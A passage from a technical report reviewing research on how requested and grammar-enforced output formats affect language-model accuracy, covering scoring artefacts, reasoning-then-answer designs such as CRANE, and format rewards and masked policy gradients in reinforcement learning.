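| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
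| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Among the open-weight models, most of the accuracy loss came from asking for the format in the prompt. When the prompt included both the grammar and examples, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the decoding mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was present without the mask.

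D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had also worked on grammar-aligned decoding, so the finding that masks cause little of the accuracy loss doesn't favour their earlier research.

Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. The models are closed, so Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the developers trained them for this.

GPT-5.4 nano did badly only when the API enforced a format other than JSON. On the MATH problems, enforcing JSON raised its accuracy by 2.2 points, but enforcing LaTeX lowered it by 28.7 and enforcing XML lowered it by 59.4. The model often put a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field instead of solving the problem. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on the same XML test where GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on enforced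 JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars.

The average of 1.6 points also hides differences between tasks. Averaging the results of the six open-weight models gives the following extra loss from the mask, in points:

| Enforced format | Science questions | Logic puzzles | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| XML | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Markdown | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
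| LaTeX | 0.9 | 0.7 | −2.2 (a gain) |

The XML grammar probably explains part of the results in the XML row. It forbids `<` and `>` inside the reasoning, so a model cannot write "since y > 0". Such inequalities are more common in mathematics and science than in logic puzzles. The doubled backslashes that LaTeX needs inside JSON may also explain some of the loss on the MATH problems. Lee and colleagues did not test either explanation. The gain for LaTeX comes from Nemotron, which lost 24.7 points when the prompt specified LaTeX but only 4.2 when the decoder enforced it.

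### Results that point the other way

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, concluded that the mask causes the loss and the request is almost free. The test used a 200-problem version of GSM8K, with five random seeds and thinking turned off:

| Model | Free | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
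| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Enforcing the format with a grammar mask lowered accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points across the three models. Requesting JSON raised accuracy for two of the models and lowered it by 3.4 points for Llama. Verma describes the gpt-oss-20b result with the mask as noisy.

Nguyen and colleagues found no harm from the mask when the prompt stayed the same, as their theorem predicts for a strict checker. They tested ten open-weight models on the last-letter puzzle, using a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field. Enforcing the format changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points for four models and raised it for the other six. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 86.7%. Alonso Silva, a member of the team, also develops the masking software they used.

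Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on short arithmetic, logic and tracking problems. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field made every output valid, compared with 61.5% when the prompt only requested JSON, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

These four studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Models | Prompt with and without the mask | Room to reason in the format | Scoring | Effect of the mask, in points |
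|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open-weight, 3 to 32 billion parameters | Same | Reasoning field | Lenient | −1.6 on average |
| Verma | Three open-weight, 8 to 20 billion | JSON requested in both | Schema not printed | Not specified | −1.2, −4.4 and −25.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten open-weight, 1.7 to 27 billion | Same | Reasoning field | Strict | 0 to +63.6 |
| Ray | Three open-weight, 0.5 to 1.7 billion | Unclear | None | Lenient and strict | −8.7 lenient, −1.0 strict |

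### How scoring changes the measured loss

Ray's results include both a lenient score and a strict one that counts only right answers in a valid object, so they show how much the score depends on the checker.

| Task | Scoring | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Lenient | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| All tasks | Strict | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Two-step arithmetic | Lenient | 32.2% | 5.3% |
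| Two-step arithmetic | Strict | 3.3% | 5.3% |

On the arithmetic problems, the mask lowered accuracy by 27 points under lenient scoring and raised it by 2 under strict scoring. Without the mask, the models solved about a third of the problems but rarely put the answer in a valid object, so a strict reward checker would have rejected most of their correct answers.

The same distinction explains much of the gap between Nguyen and colleagues' results and those of the other studies. They count JSON inside a Markdown code fence as a failure. Gemma 2 9B therefore scored 0% on GSM8K when it was only prompted for JSON, and 86.7% when the decoder enforced JSON with an integer answer. The gain would have been much smaller if the checker had removed the fence.

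In Lee and colleagues' tests, the mask lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%. They used lenient scoring, so this drop doesn't show how the mask would affect accuracy under a strict checker. The mask also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. It did not reach 100%, probably because some outputs ran out of tokens. If valid and invalid outputs were equally accurate, a strict checker would report about 32% accuracy without the mask and 51% with it, a gain of about 19 points.

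Even a checker meant to be lenient can miss right answers more often in one format than in another. Lee and colleagues first scored the MATH problems with fixed extraction rules and symbolic comparison, and found that requiring a format lowered accuracy by an average of 10.1 points. But the rules had rejected many right answers in the structured outputs, such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the reference was "3,5,7". When they used a language model to compare each response with the reference instead, the drop shrank to 6.6 points, so about a third of the original drop had come from the scoring.

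The rules failed most often on Markdown. For outputs generated without a mask, they rejected answers that the language model judge accepted in 3.3% of free responses, 4.4% of JSON responses and 10.5% of Markdown responses. The judge rejected answers that the rules accepted in about 0.1% of cases. The judge, GPT-5.4 nano, was also one of the models under test, but most open-weight models also lost accuracy on the science questions and logic puzzles, which did not need a judge.

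Scoring errors can also make a format look helpful. Verma scored the same free-form GSM8K answers from Qwen3-8B with three extraction rules and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. In the JSON test, the same model's accuracy rose from 90.9% to 95.1% when the prompt requested JSON. Some of that gain may have come from easier answer extraction rather than better arithmetic.

### Could the mask alone have caused the loss?

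The limit from the previous section helps to test these results: with the same prompt and checker, an exact mask cannot change accuracy by more than the share of unmasked outputs that break the grammar. Several studies report that share, or one close to it:

| Test | Valid outputs without the mask | Largest change the mask could cause | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, tool calls, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0 points | 0 |
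| Verma, tool calls, Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 15.5 | +5.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight-name puzzle, Qwen3.5-9B | 60.4% | 39.6 | +19.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, open-weight average | 55.7% | 44.3 | −1.6 |
| Ray, object tracking | 98.7% | 1.3 | −12.5 |
| Ray, calendar requests | 100% | 0 | −43.5 |

Ray's two results are far outside the limit, and sampling error is too small to explain them. Something besides exact masking must have changed.

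In the calendar test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request for a meeting into a JSON object with fields such as `attendee` and `duration_minutes`. It got 91.5% of 200 requests right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. Every output was valid in both conditions. All 104 errors under the schema included a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Ray does not explain why.

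The prompts may have differed. The prompt that Ray prints never mentions the name `duration_minutes`, yet the model used every required field name in all 200 unmasked outputs, so those runs probably had fuller instructions. The engine may also have blocked some texts that the schema allows, for example because of their spacing or field order. Either way, the 43.5-point difference is between two complete setups, and a designer should not read it as the effect of masking alone.

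The limit also applies to Verma's result for Llama. If the mask was exact and the prompt and scoring stayed the same, a loss of 25.3 points means that at least 25.3% of the unmasked outputs broke the grammar and still counted as right. A strict checker would have rejected those answers, so the mask would not have lowered the score.

### Room to reason

A schema with only an answer field forces the model to answer before it has written any working. This matters most for small models that have no separate thinking phase. In a smaller test with four models, Ray found that accuracy was 26.8% with an enforced answer-only schema and 36.5% with a schema that added a rationale field. Both formats were masked, so the difference comes from what the schema required the model to write.

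Llama-3.1-8B also lost no accuracy in Verma's tool-call test, where the model only had to pick a function and fill in its arguments. Its large loss was on GSM8K, which requires several steps of arithmetic. A schema without room for those steps could have caused the loss, but Verma does not print the schema.

Even with a reasoning field, a model may not reason as it would in a free answer. Lee and colleagues included such a field, but 71% of structured outputs were still shorter than the free answers to the same questions. The median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong least often when the two outputs had similar lengths, and more than 40% of the time when the lengths differed most. The pattern was nearly identical with and without the mask. The correlation may not be causal, since a question that confuses the model could change both the length and the answer.

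Some models reason especially badly inside JSON on certain tasks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two enforced formats, one with the reasoning inside the JSON object and one with the reasoning in ordinary text before it. On the last-letter puzzle, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% with the first format and 71.0% with the second. On GSM8K, it scored 71.8% and 77.8%. The next section examines the second format as a remedy.

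A token limit can cut off the model's reasoning under one format but not another. Verma first measured Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K without a required format as 27.2%, although the model normally scores about 92%. Its thinking mode was on, and it reached the token limit before giving an answer. Turning thinking off removed the error. In a separate test without thinking, the model scored 51.55% with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. A study that uses a tight limit may therefore favour whichever format makes the model write less.

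### Prompts that change the result

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the mask. Lee and colleagues tried three prompts for each format, showing the model the grammar, some examples, or both. For Nemotron on the MATH problems, requesting XML gave these changes from free-form accuracy, in points:

| What the prompt showed | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar only | −1.4 | −4.5 |
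| Examples only | −44.9 | −1.9 |
| Grammar and examples | +3.7 | −1.5 |

A study that used only examples would have found that requesting the format severely reduced accuracy and that the mask restored it, while one that showed both would have found a small gain from the request and a loss from the mask. Nemotron is an extreme case. Across all the open-weight models, most of the loss remained even with a fuller prompt.

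Prompt wording also affects how often a model follows the format, and enforcing the format during decoding can make scores less sensitive to wording. Nguyen and colleagues described the GSM8K task to Qwen3-8B in three ways while requesting the same JSON object. Under strict scoring, the model's accuracy averaged 56.7%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points across the wordings. When the decoder enforced JSON with an integer answer, the average rose to 90.9% and the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points.

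The grammar should accept the words that the prompt asks for. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Enforcing those two labels changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When they kept the prompt but blocked both labels, the models had to choose substitutes with the same meaning, such as "Good" and "Bad", and accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

Some of Nguyen and colleagues' other gains came from giving the decoder information about the answer. In the last-letter puzzle with four names, a stricter grammar allowed only four-letter answers. When Llama 3 8B reasoned in ordinary text first, enforcing JSON alone left its accuracy at 53.6%, and adding the four-letter rule raised it to 71.0%. The rule helped the model correct slips such as writing "oya" for "oyaa". This gain is useful to someone who wants right answers, but it isn't evidence of how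 much requiring JSON lowers accuracy.

### Differences between models

In Verma's study, only the model changed, and the cost of the mask still ranged from 1.2 to 25.3 points. But the same model can also give opposite results in different studies, as Qwen3-8B does:

| Study and task | Free | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, MATH problems | 84.0% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
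| Lee and colleagues, logic puzzles | 63.1% | 54.8% | 52.7% |
| Verma, GSM8K | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, last-letter puzzle | – | 75.6% | 75.6% |

The choice of model can't explain these differences. GSM8K is easier than MATH, and its answers are plain numbers, so the model has less notation to fit into a JSON string. The prompts and scoring also differ.

A model's training may also matter. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared base models, which have learnt only to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. Across 11 models, base models often improved under constrained decoding. Instruction-tuned models often got worse on tasks requiring longer text but stayed stable on classification.

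One possible reason, based on Schall and de Melo's analysis of token probabilities, is that the mask pushed models away from their more probable phrasing and into less probable structured text. Adapting the prompts and adding more examples helped. Reinforcement learning can start from either kind of model, so a team should measure how much the format lowers accuracy on the version it plans to train.

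Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tested whether the output format caused the differences in average scores. They considered causal structures in which the instruction, the format, both or neither affect the quality of the answer. GPT-4o's average scores rose, fell or stayed the same depending on the task, but the causal analysis found no effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the wording of the instruction was also involved.

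A test with few questions can miss a loss of a few points, so failing to find an effect does not prove that it is zero. But the result is a reason not to attribute every difference between two averages to the format. Yuan and colleagues also found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This finding and the results for commercial models in *The Format Tax* suggest that structured output does not inherently reduce accuracy. None of these studies tested the frontier models released since the summer of 2026.

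A required format can also appear to improve accuracy because the free-form baseline is weak. Lee and colleagues found that 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's free answers to the logic puzzles were guesses with no reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented this. SmolLM3-3B scored below chance on the four-option science questions, so limiting its answer to valid options could raise its score without improving its reasoning. But GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast appeared to reason better on the logic puzzles in a structured format, since their wrong free answers usually reached the wrong conclusion rather than just naming the wrong option.

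Model choice, prompts, room to reason and scoring all affect the results. Differences in scoring and prompts best explain the conflicting results on the mask, because the theorem rules out a loss under strict scoring with the same prompt unless the engine blocks valid answers. The accuracy lost by requesting a format depends more on the model and the task. For a mid-sized open-weight model on hard reasoning tasks, the average loss of 4 points in *The Format Tax* is a reasonable starting guess, but individual combinations range from large gains to losses of more than 40 points.

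### What a designer should measure

A team can find its own format cost with three sets of outputs on the same problems: free answers, answers with the format requested, and answers with the format requested and enforced. Scoring the requested but unmasked outputs twice separates mistakes in the answer from mistakes in the format. The following figures are hypothetical:

| Score | Prompt and decoder | Checker | Accuracy |
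|---|---|---|---|
| F | Free answer | Lenient | 80% |
| R | Format requested | Lenient | 76% |
| S | The same outputs as for R | Strict | 60% |
| M | Format requested and enforced | Strict | 74% |

The total cost then splits into three parts:

```
F − M = (F − R) + (R − S) − (M − S)
    6 =    4    +    16   −    14
```

Asking for the format lowers accuracy by 4 points because the model solves fewer problems. Strict reading lowers it by another 16 because the model often breaks the format, and the mask recovers 14 of those points. A team that compared only F with M would see a 6-point drop and might wrongly blame the mask.

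M should not be clearly lower than S. If it is, the engine may be blocking valid outputs, or the prompt may have changed between the two runs. The team can fix either fault before training.

A reviewer should check the lenient scores by reading a sample of rejected answers from each condition to see whether the checker misses more right answers in one format than in another. The token limit should be the same in every condition and high enough that almost all outputs finish. The team should try several wordings of the prompt and use the exact schema and engine version planned for training.

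Small differences need many problems. Suppose a share b of the problems is right only without the format, and a share c is right only with it. The estimated cost is b − c, and with n problems its standard error is:

```
standard error = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )
```

With 500 problems, b = 12% and c = 8%, the estimated accuracy loss is 4 points, with a standard error of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 8 points. If 20% of the answers change, a team needs about 3,100 problems to distinguish a loss of 1.6 points from zero.

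Many answers change for reasons unrelated to the format. Lee and colleagues found that 24.1% of answers that were correct without a required format became wrong when the prompt requested one, and 25.9% when the decoder also enforced it. But they sampled each answer only once, with ordinary randomness, so some of those answers would also have changed on a second attempt without a required format. Sampling twice without a required format shows how much variation to expect from randomness alone.

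## Can a model reason freely and still give a strictly parsed answer?

A reward checker needs only the answer to be in a strict format, so a designer can let the model reason in ordinary text and constrain only the part the checker reads. This requires a rule for where the reasoning ends, and the model still has to copy its conclusion correctly into the answer.

### Why an answer-only grammar limits the model

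*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proved that a grammar with a finite set of outputs and no room for reasoning limits which problems a language model can solve. For example, a model might be asked whether a car can drive between two places on a map of one-way streets. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model may have just one token to answer with. It must then do all the work in a single pass through its layers, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the size of the map.

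The limit is TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, where depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort, but most researchers believe they cannot follow a path whose length grows with the size of the map.

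The proof has four steps:

1. A finite grammar has a longest output, with N tokens.
2. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a threshold circuit of some fixed depth D can compute one token of a transformer's output.
3. Applying the mask adds only a fixed amount of depth, which D can include.
4. N of these circuits in a row have depth N × D. Neither number depends on the length of the input, so the whole computation stays in TC⁰.

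The street problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, so TC⁰ can contain it only if TC⁰ and NL are equal, which few researchers expect. The limit disappears when the model has room to reason, because for any step-by-step computation, some transformer can carry it out by writing one token per step. Banerjee and colleagues show that this still works under a mask if the grammar allows a suitable reasoning part before the answer.

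The result assumes a deterministic model with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length. It does not settle whether the same holds for infinite grammars, so it applies to the fraction format only if the designer limits the number of digits.

The theorem also concerns what happens as problems grow, not how accurate a model is on a particular map. Any fixed token limit makes the set of outputs finite, so the theorem formally covers even a model with room for 10,000 tokens of reasoning, but the permitted depth is then too large for the limit to matter in practice. A model that chooses to answer in one word has the same limit as one forced to by a mask, so the mask itself is not the cause. The theorem is therefore a reason to leave room for reasoning, but not a reason to prefer any particular way of doing so.

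### CRANE

CRANE, Banerjee and colleagues' method, turns the mask on at `<<` and off at `>>`. The prompt includes instructions and worked examples for writing every formula between these markers.

1. The model writes freely until `<<` appears.
2. The engine then allows only a valid formula followed by `>>`.
3. After `>>`, the model writes freely again until the next `<<` or the end of the output.

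The third step lets the model mark intermediate formulas and continue reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues tested nine models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems in which variables replace the names and numbers, so that the answer is a formula. The averages across the nine models are:

| Method | Correct | Valid formula | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar from the first token | 28% | 96% | 26 |
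| Free reasoning, no mask | 32% | 89% | 185 |
| CRANE | 37% | 94% | 196 |

CRANE beat free reasoning by 2 to 10 points on every model. It also blocked variables that the problem did not define, which narrowed the possible answers and may explain some of the gain. CRANE does not guarantee a valid answer, because nothing forces the model to write a final `<<` before it stops or runs out of tokens.

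The second test, FOLIO, has 203 problems that a model must translate into formal logic. On three models, CRANE scored 3 to 7 points higher than masking from the start. The FOLIO grammar allowed reasoning in comments, so a lack of room to reason cannot fully explain the difference.

CRANE needs access to the model's token scores, which many commercial APIs do not provide.

### Other ways to separate the two

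| Design | How the model reasons | How it gives the answer | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning field | In the first field of a masked object | In a later field of the same object | 1 |
| Trigger token | In free text, until it produces a chosen token | The trigger starts the mask | 1 |
| Second call | In a free answer to the question | Another call rewrites that answer in the format | 2 |
| Draft-conditioned decoding | In a free draft | A masked call receives the question and the draft | 2 |
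| Hidden thinking | In a separate section before the visible output | In the visible output, under the mask | 1 |

A reasoning field has to come before the answer field. Anthropic's API puts optional fields last, so the reasoning field should be required there.

Nguyen and colleagues use the end-of-output token, along with a padding token, as a trigger. When the model would otherwise stop, the decoder starts applying the mask, which forces the model to write the answer object.

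*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) introduced draft-conditioned decoding. In its example, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the answer in JSON. Under an ordinary mask, it answers 27, the value of the intermediate expression 2x − 1. With a free draft to read first, it correctly answers 14.

The draft also makes the required format more likely. A model usually begins its answer to a question with a word, so the mask has to force an unlikely opening brace. That brace becomes likely when a finished draft and a request for JSON come before it. M(s), the product of the allowed probabilities, then moves closer to 1, and the mask distorts the model's distribution less.

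Reddy and colleagues can also generate several drafts and keep the one whose formatted answer has the highest M(s). This selects the answer that the mask interfered with least, which is not necessarily the correct one. It also favours short outputs, because each extra token multiplies M(s) by at most 1.

### Accuracy recovered and its cost

Nguyen and colleagues compared three of these designs on the same tasks. The accuracies below are averages over nine models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, all with masked answers. The token counts cover six of those models.

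| Design | GSM8K | Last letters of four names | Last letters of eight names | Tokens generated on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning field | 81.2% | 48.6% | 25.0% | 169 |
| Trigger token | 85.0% | 72.1% | 38.6% | 236 |
| Second call | 83.5% | 71.5% | 37.8% | 226 |

As with Llama 3 8B earlier, free reasoning helped far more on the last-letter puzzles than on GSM8K. The trigger accounts for fewer than 15 of the extra tokens in a free answer, and longer reasoning accounts for the rest.

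The comparison is biased toward the second call in two ways. Qwen3-32B, which is much larger than any of the nine models, did the reformatting. The table also counts only generated tokens, so it omits the tokens the second call reads from the first answer. Nguyen and colleagues say that adding the second call nearly doubles token use. The trigger did slightly better even without using a larger model, so it is the better choice where the team controls the decoder.

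Reddy and colleagues tested a draft against a masked object that already had a field for the steps. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the draft raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 77.8% on GSM8K and from 29.0% to 41.9% on 500 MATH problems. Free answers to the MATH problems averaged 51.8%, so the draft recovered a little more than half of the accuracy lost with the masked object.

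The model that formats the answer can be smaller than the one that reasons. A 7-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter formatter scored about 91% on GSM8K, compared with 86% for a single masked 14-billion-parameter model. A team can also sample many drafts, take a majority vote and format only the winner. With 13 drafts, this raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 78% to 83%.

Lee and colleagues tested a second call and hidden thinking on their six open-weight models. The table averages the models' rounded results and shows the change from free answers with the same thinking setting, in points:

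| Task | One call | Two calls | One call with thinking | Two calls with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | −3.8 | +2.8 | +2.0 | +10.0 |
| MATH problems | −7.2 | +1.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Logic puzzles | −4.0 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +10.3 |

Adding either a second call or thinking removed most of the average loss. Compared with one call and no thinking, a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them in 2. Thinking improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11, including 8 on the logic puzzles.

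On the MATH problems, enforcing JSON cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 84.0% to 68.4%. A second call raised it to 82.1%, and thinking raised it to 92.5%, slightly above the 91.9% the model scored with thinking and free-form answers.

Thinking seems to work because the requested format barely affects it. The number of thinking tokens for a question was similar whether or not the prompt requested a format (a correlation of 0.72), and at most 3% of the sentences in the thinking mentioned formatting. Lee and colleagues estimate that a second call roughly doubles the number of tokens used. Thinking needs no extra call but can use thousands of tokens.

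For writing tasks in LaTeX, a second call recovered only part of the lost quality. Thinking did not close the gap and sometimes widened it.

### Where does the answer begin?

If the output is free text followed by a strict answer, the boundary between them needs its own definition. A strict grammar for the answer is not enough, as these invented examples show:

| Boundary rule | Output | Problem |
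|---|---|---|
| Any text, then a fraction | `The length is 13/4` | The answer could be 13/4, or 3/4 after reasoning that ends in "1" |
| `<<` starts the mask | `In Python, 1 << 3 is 8` | The mask starts while the model is still reasoning |
| The answer is in the first pair of markers | `<<4/3>> pieces per metre, so each is <<3/4>> metres` | The checker reads an intermediate result |
| The answer is in the last pair of markers | `<<4/3>> pieces per metre, so each` | The output stopped early, and the checker again reads an intermediate result |
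| The answer starts at the first brace | `The roots are {3, 5}. {"answer":5}` | The JSON parser receives text that is not JSON |

One unambiguous format is "reasoning, marker, answer, end", where the reasoning may not contain the marker. The first marker then always ends the reasoning, and each output has only one parse. The decoder can enforce this format by starting the mask at the first marker and stopping after one answer. A model that writes the marker by accident has to answer too early, so the marker should be a string that reasoning rarely needs. CRANE avoids early answers by returning to free text, but the checker then needs a separate rule to decide which formula is final.

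A reasoning field has a similar problem. JSON marks the end of a string with a quotation mark, so the model must escape any quotation marks in its reasoning. Lee and colleagues' XML grammar instead kept the boundary clear by banning angle brackets from the reasoning, so the model couldn't use < or > to write inequalities there.

A special token, such as the one that ends the output, is safer because ordinary text cannot produce it. This protection ends when the server converts the tokens to text, because the server may drop the special token, or the model may have spelled out the same characters in its reasoning. The server should therefore split the output before converting it and return the reasoning and the answer separately.

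The checker must also grade only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the reference answer was −2. The model mentioned −2 in its working but gave 1 as its final answer, and the fixed extraction rules marked the response correct.

### When the reported answer differs from the reasoning

A second call to format the answer can bring back the lenient reading that the grammar was meant to remove. Suppose the free answer to the rope task ends with "3/4 or 4/3". The formatter has to output a single fraction. If it outputs 3/4, the same guess a lenient checker would have made, the strict checker receives a well-formed, correct answer even though the first model did not choose between the two.

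Copying errors also occur within a single output. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a model correctly listed the last letters a, a, d and y, then reported "aaday". The four-letter rule corrected this error, but it would have allowed "adya", which has four letters in the wrong order.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect of this step indirectly, by keeping the reasoning of six models fixed and changing only how the formatter extracted the answer. Adding a mask that required four letters raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points, so at least that share of the reported answers must have changed.

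Lee and colleagues' detailed results include a much larger failure. In one test, a second call rewrote Qwen3-8B's free answers to the logic puzzles in LaTeX. Accuracy fell by 36.3 points from 63.1% when the rewriting prompt showed only the grammar, but rose by 4.5 points when it showed examples instead. Some of the loss may come from how the scoring software read the LaTeX, but a team should test the second prompt as carefully as the first.

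A gain in accuracy can also be a sign of disagreement, because a perfect copy would be exactly as accurate as the free answer. Two calls with thinking scored about 10 points higher than the free answer on two of the tasks. One likely reason is that some free answers ran out of tokens and the second call, with a new token limit, supplied the missing answer. The second call also included the original question, so the model could have solved some problems again. Easier answer extraction may also account for part of the gain.

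All these figures are net changes, which can hide most of the disagreement. If a formatter turns 40 right answers out of 1,000 into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by only 1 point, but at least 7% of the answers change. The mismatch rate of 1.5% to 1.8% that Galeone and colleagues reported is the closest to a direct count, but it is a share of failures, not of all answers.

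A team can measure the full rate by asking the model to end its free reasoning with a marked answer, parsing that answer with the shared grammar, and comparing it with the formatted answer. If the marked answer parses, ordinary code can copy it into the final object, which removes the second call and the risk of a copying error.

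## What happens when the grammar is enforced during reinforcement learning?

A designer who trains a model with a strict checker has to decide how to treat rollouts that break the format. The main arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Mask in training | Mask in use | Effect on an unreadable rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | No | No | It scores the same as a wrong answer |
| Format reward | No | No | It misses a separate reward for readable output |
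| Masked rollouts | Yes | Usually | The mask prevents it, unless the output stops early |
| Mask after training | No | Yes | It depends on the reward used in training |

Enforcing the grammar during reinforcement learning affects how often the model gets a useful reward, which probabilities the training software has to compute, and whether the model learns the format.

### Groups with nothing to learn from

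Suppose a model solves a problem in 25% of its rollouts and, independently, writes a readable answer in 20%. Then only 5% of rollouts are both correct and readable. If only those earn a reward, a group of eight rollouts has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of earning no reward and so giving no training signal.

With a grammar mask, the checker can read nearly every rollout. If accuracy stays at 25%, only 0.75⁸, or 10%, of groups of eight have no right answer. Even if the format lowers accuracy to 15%, the share is 27%.

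The gain is much smaller for a model that already follows the format. If 98% of its outputs are readable without a mask, adding one lowers the share of groups with no reward only from 10.6% to 10.0%. The problem can also shrink during training, because only readable rollouts are rewarded, so training reinforces the format along with the task.

### Rewarding the format separately

A format reward gives the model something to learn from before it solves any problems. DeepSeek's work on its R1 reasoning models made format rewards well known in 2025. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) gives a reward of 0 or 1 for the tags around the reasoning and the answer. It computes a separate reward by comparing the JSON object's fields and length with those of the reference.

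The format reward can also reinforce wrong answers. Suppose a readable output earns 0.2, a right answer earns another 1, and a group of eight contains two readable wrong answers and six unreadable outputs. The average reward is 0.05, so the wrong answers score 0.15 above average and training makes them more likely. Training also makes the unreadable outputs less likely, even if one of them contains correct working.

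Making the format reward smaller doesn't always help. If the training method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (0.087 here), the two wrong answers score 1.73 standard deviations above average, and would still do so with a format reward of 0.02 or 2. Once every rollout in a group is readable, the format reward cancels out and only correctness affects the scores.

Multiplying the format and accuracy rewards keeps a model from being rewarded for well-formatted output with no correct content. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests models that turn images into structured data, multiplies the share of correct fields by 1 if the output matches the schema and by 0.8 if it doesn't, so an output with no correct fields gets zero either way. Training with this reward greatly increased the share of outputs that matched the schema, but field accuracy rose only slightly.

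A designer can also give partial credit for the format. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) found an all-or-nothing schema reward too sparse for complex schemas. They instead rewarded the share of the output's tokens that a validator marked correct, and combined this with a learned reward model. The share of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs that met the schema and its instructions rose from 36.5% to 79.7%, compared with 60.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

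Lu and colleagues' validator repairs broken JSON so that it can score the rest, which makes it lenient again. A model could also raise its score by padding, since one wrong token gives 95% in a 20-token output but 99.5% in a 200-token output. They do not report this behaviour, but a designer should check for it.

Different parts of a format reward can prevent different errors. In *RL-Struct* (2025), removing the reward for valid JSON caused a sharp rise in syntax errors, while removing the reward for structure led to missing fields.

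### The policy gradient under a mask

Masked rollouts come from a different probability distribution than free ones, and the training update has to take this into account. Let p be the model's own probability for a token and P its probability under the mask. Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens at that step, which the section on masking called mₜ. For an allowed token v after the text x:

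```
P(v | x)     = p(v | x) / Z(x)
log P(v | x) = log p(v | x) − log Z(x)
```

The gradient of the average reward follows in three steps:

1. The average reward J is the sum of P(s) × R(s) over all valid outputs s, where R(s) is the reward.
2. The gradient of P(s) equals P(s) times the gradient of log P(s), so ∇J is the average of R(s) × ∇log P(s) over masked rollouts.
3. The logarithm of P(s) is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, which gives:

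```
∇J = E[ R(s) × Σ ( ∇log p(sₜ | earlier tokens) − ∇log Zₜ ) ]
```

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved that this kind of update is a valid policy gradient. They studied agents that play strategy games, where a mask blocks illegal moves. The mask either leaves a move's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the usual policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy.

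Their example has four options with equal scores, one of which the mask blocks. The agent picks the first option and earns a reward of 1. The gradient for each score is:

| Option | Without the mask in the gradient | With the mask in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | +0.75 | +0.67 |
| Allowed | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Blocked | −0.25 | 0 |
| Allowed | −0.25 | −0.33 |

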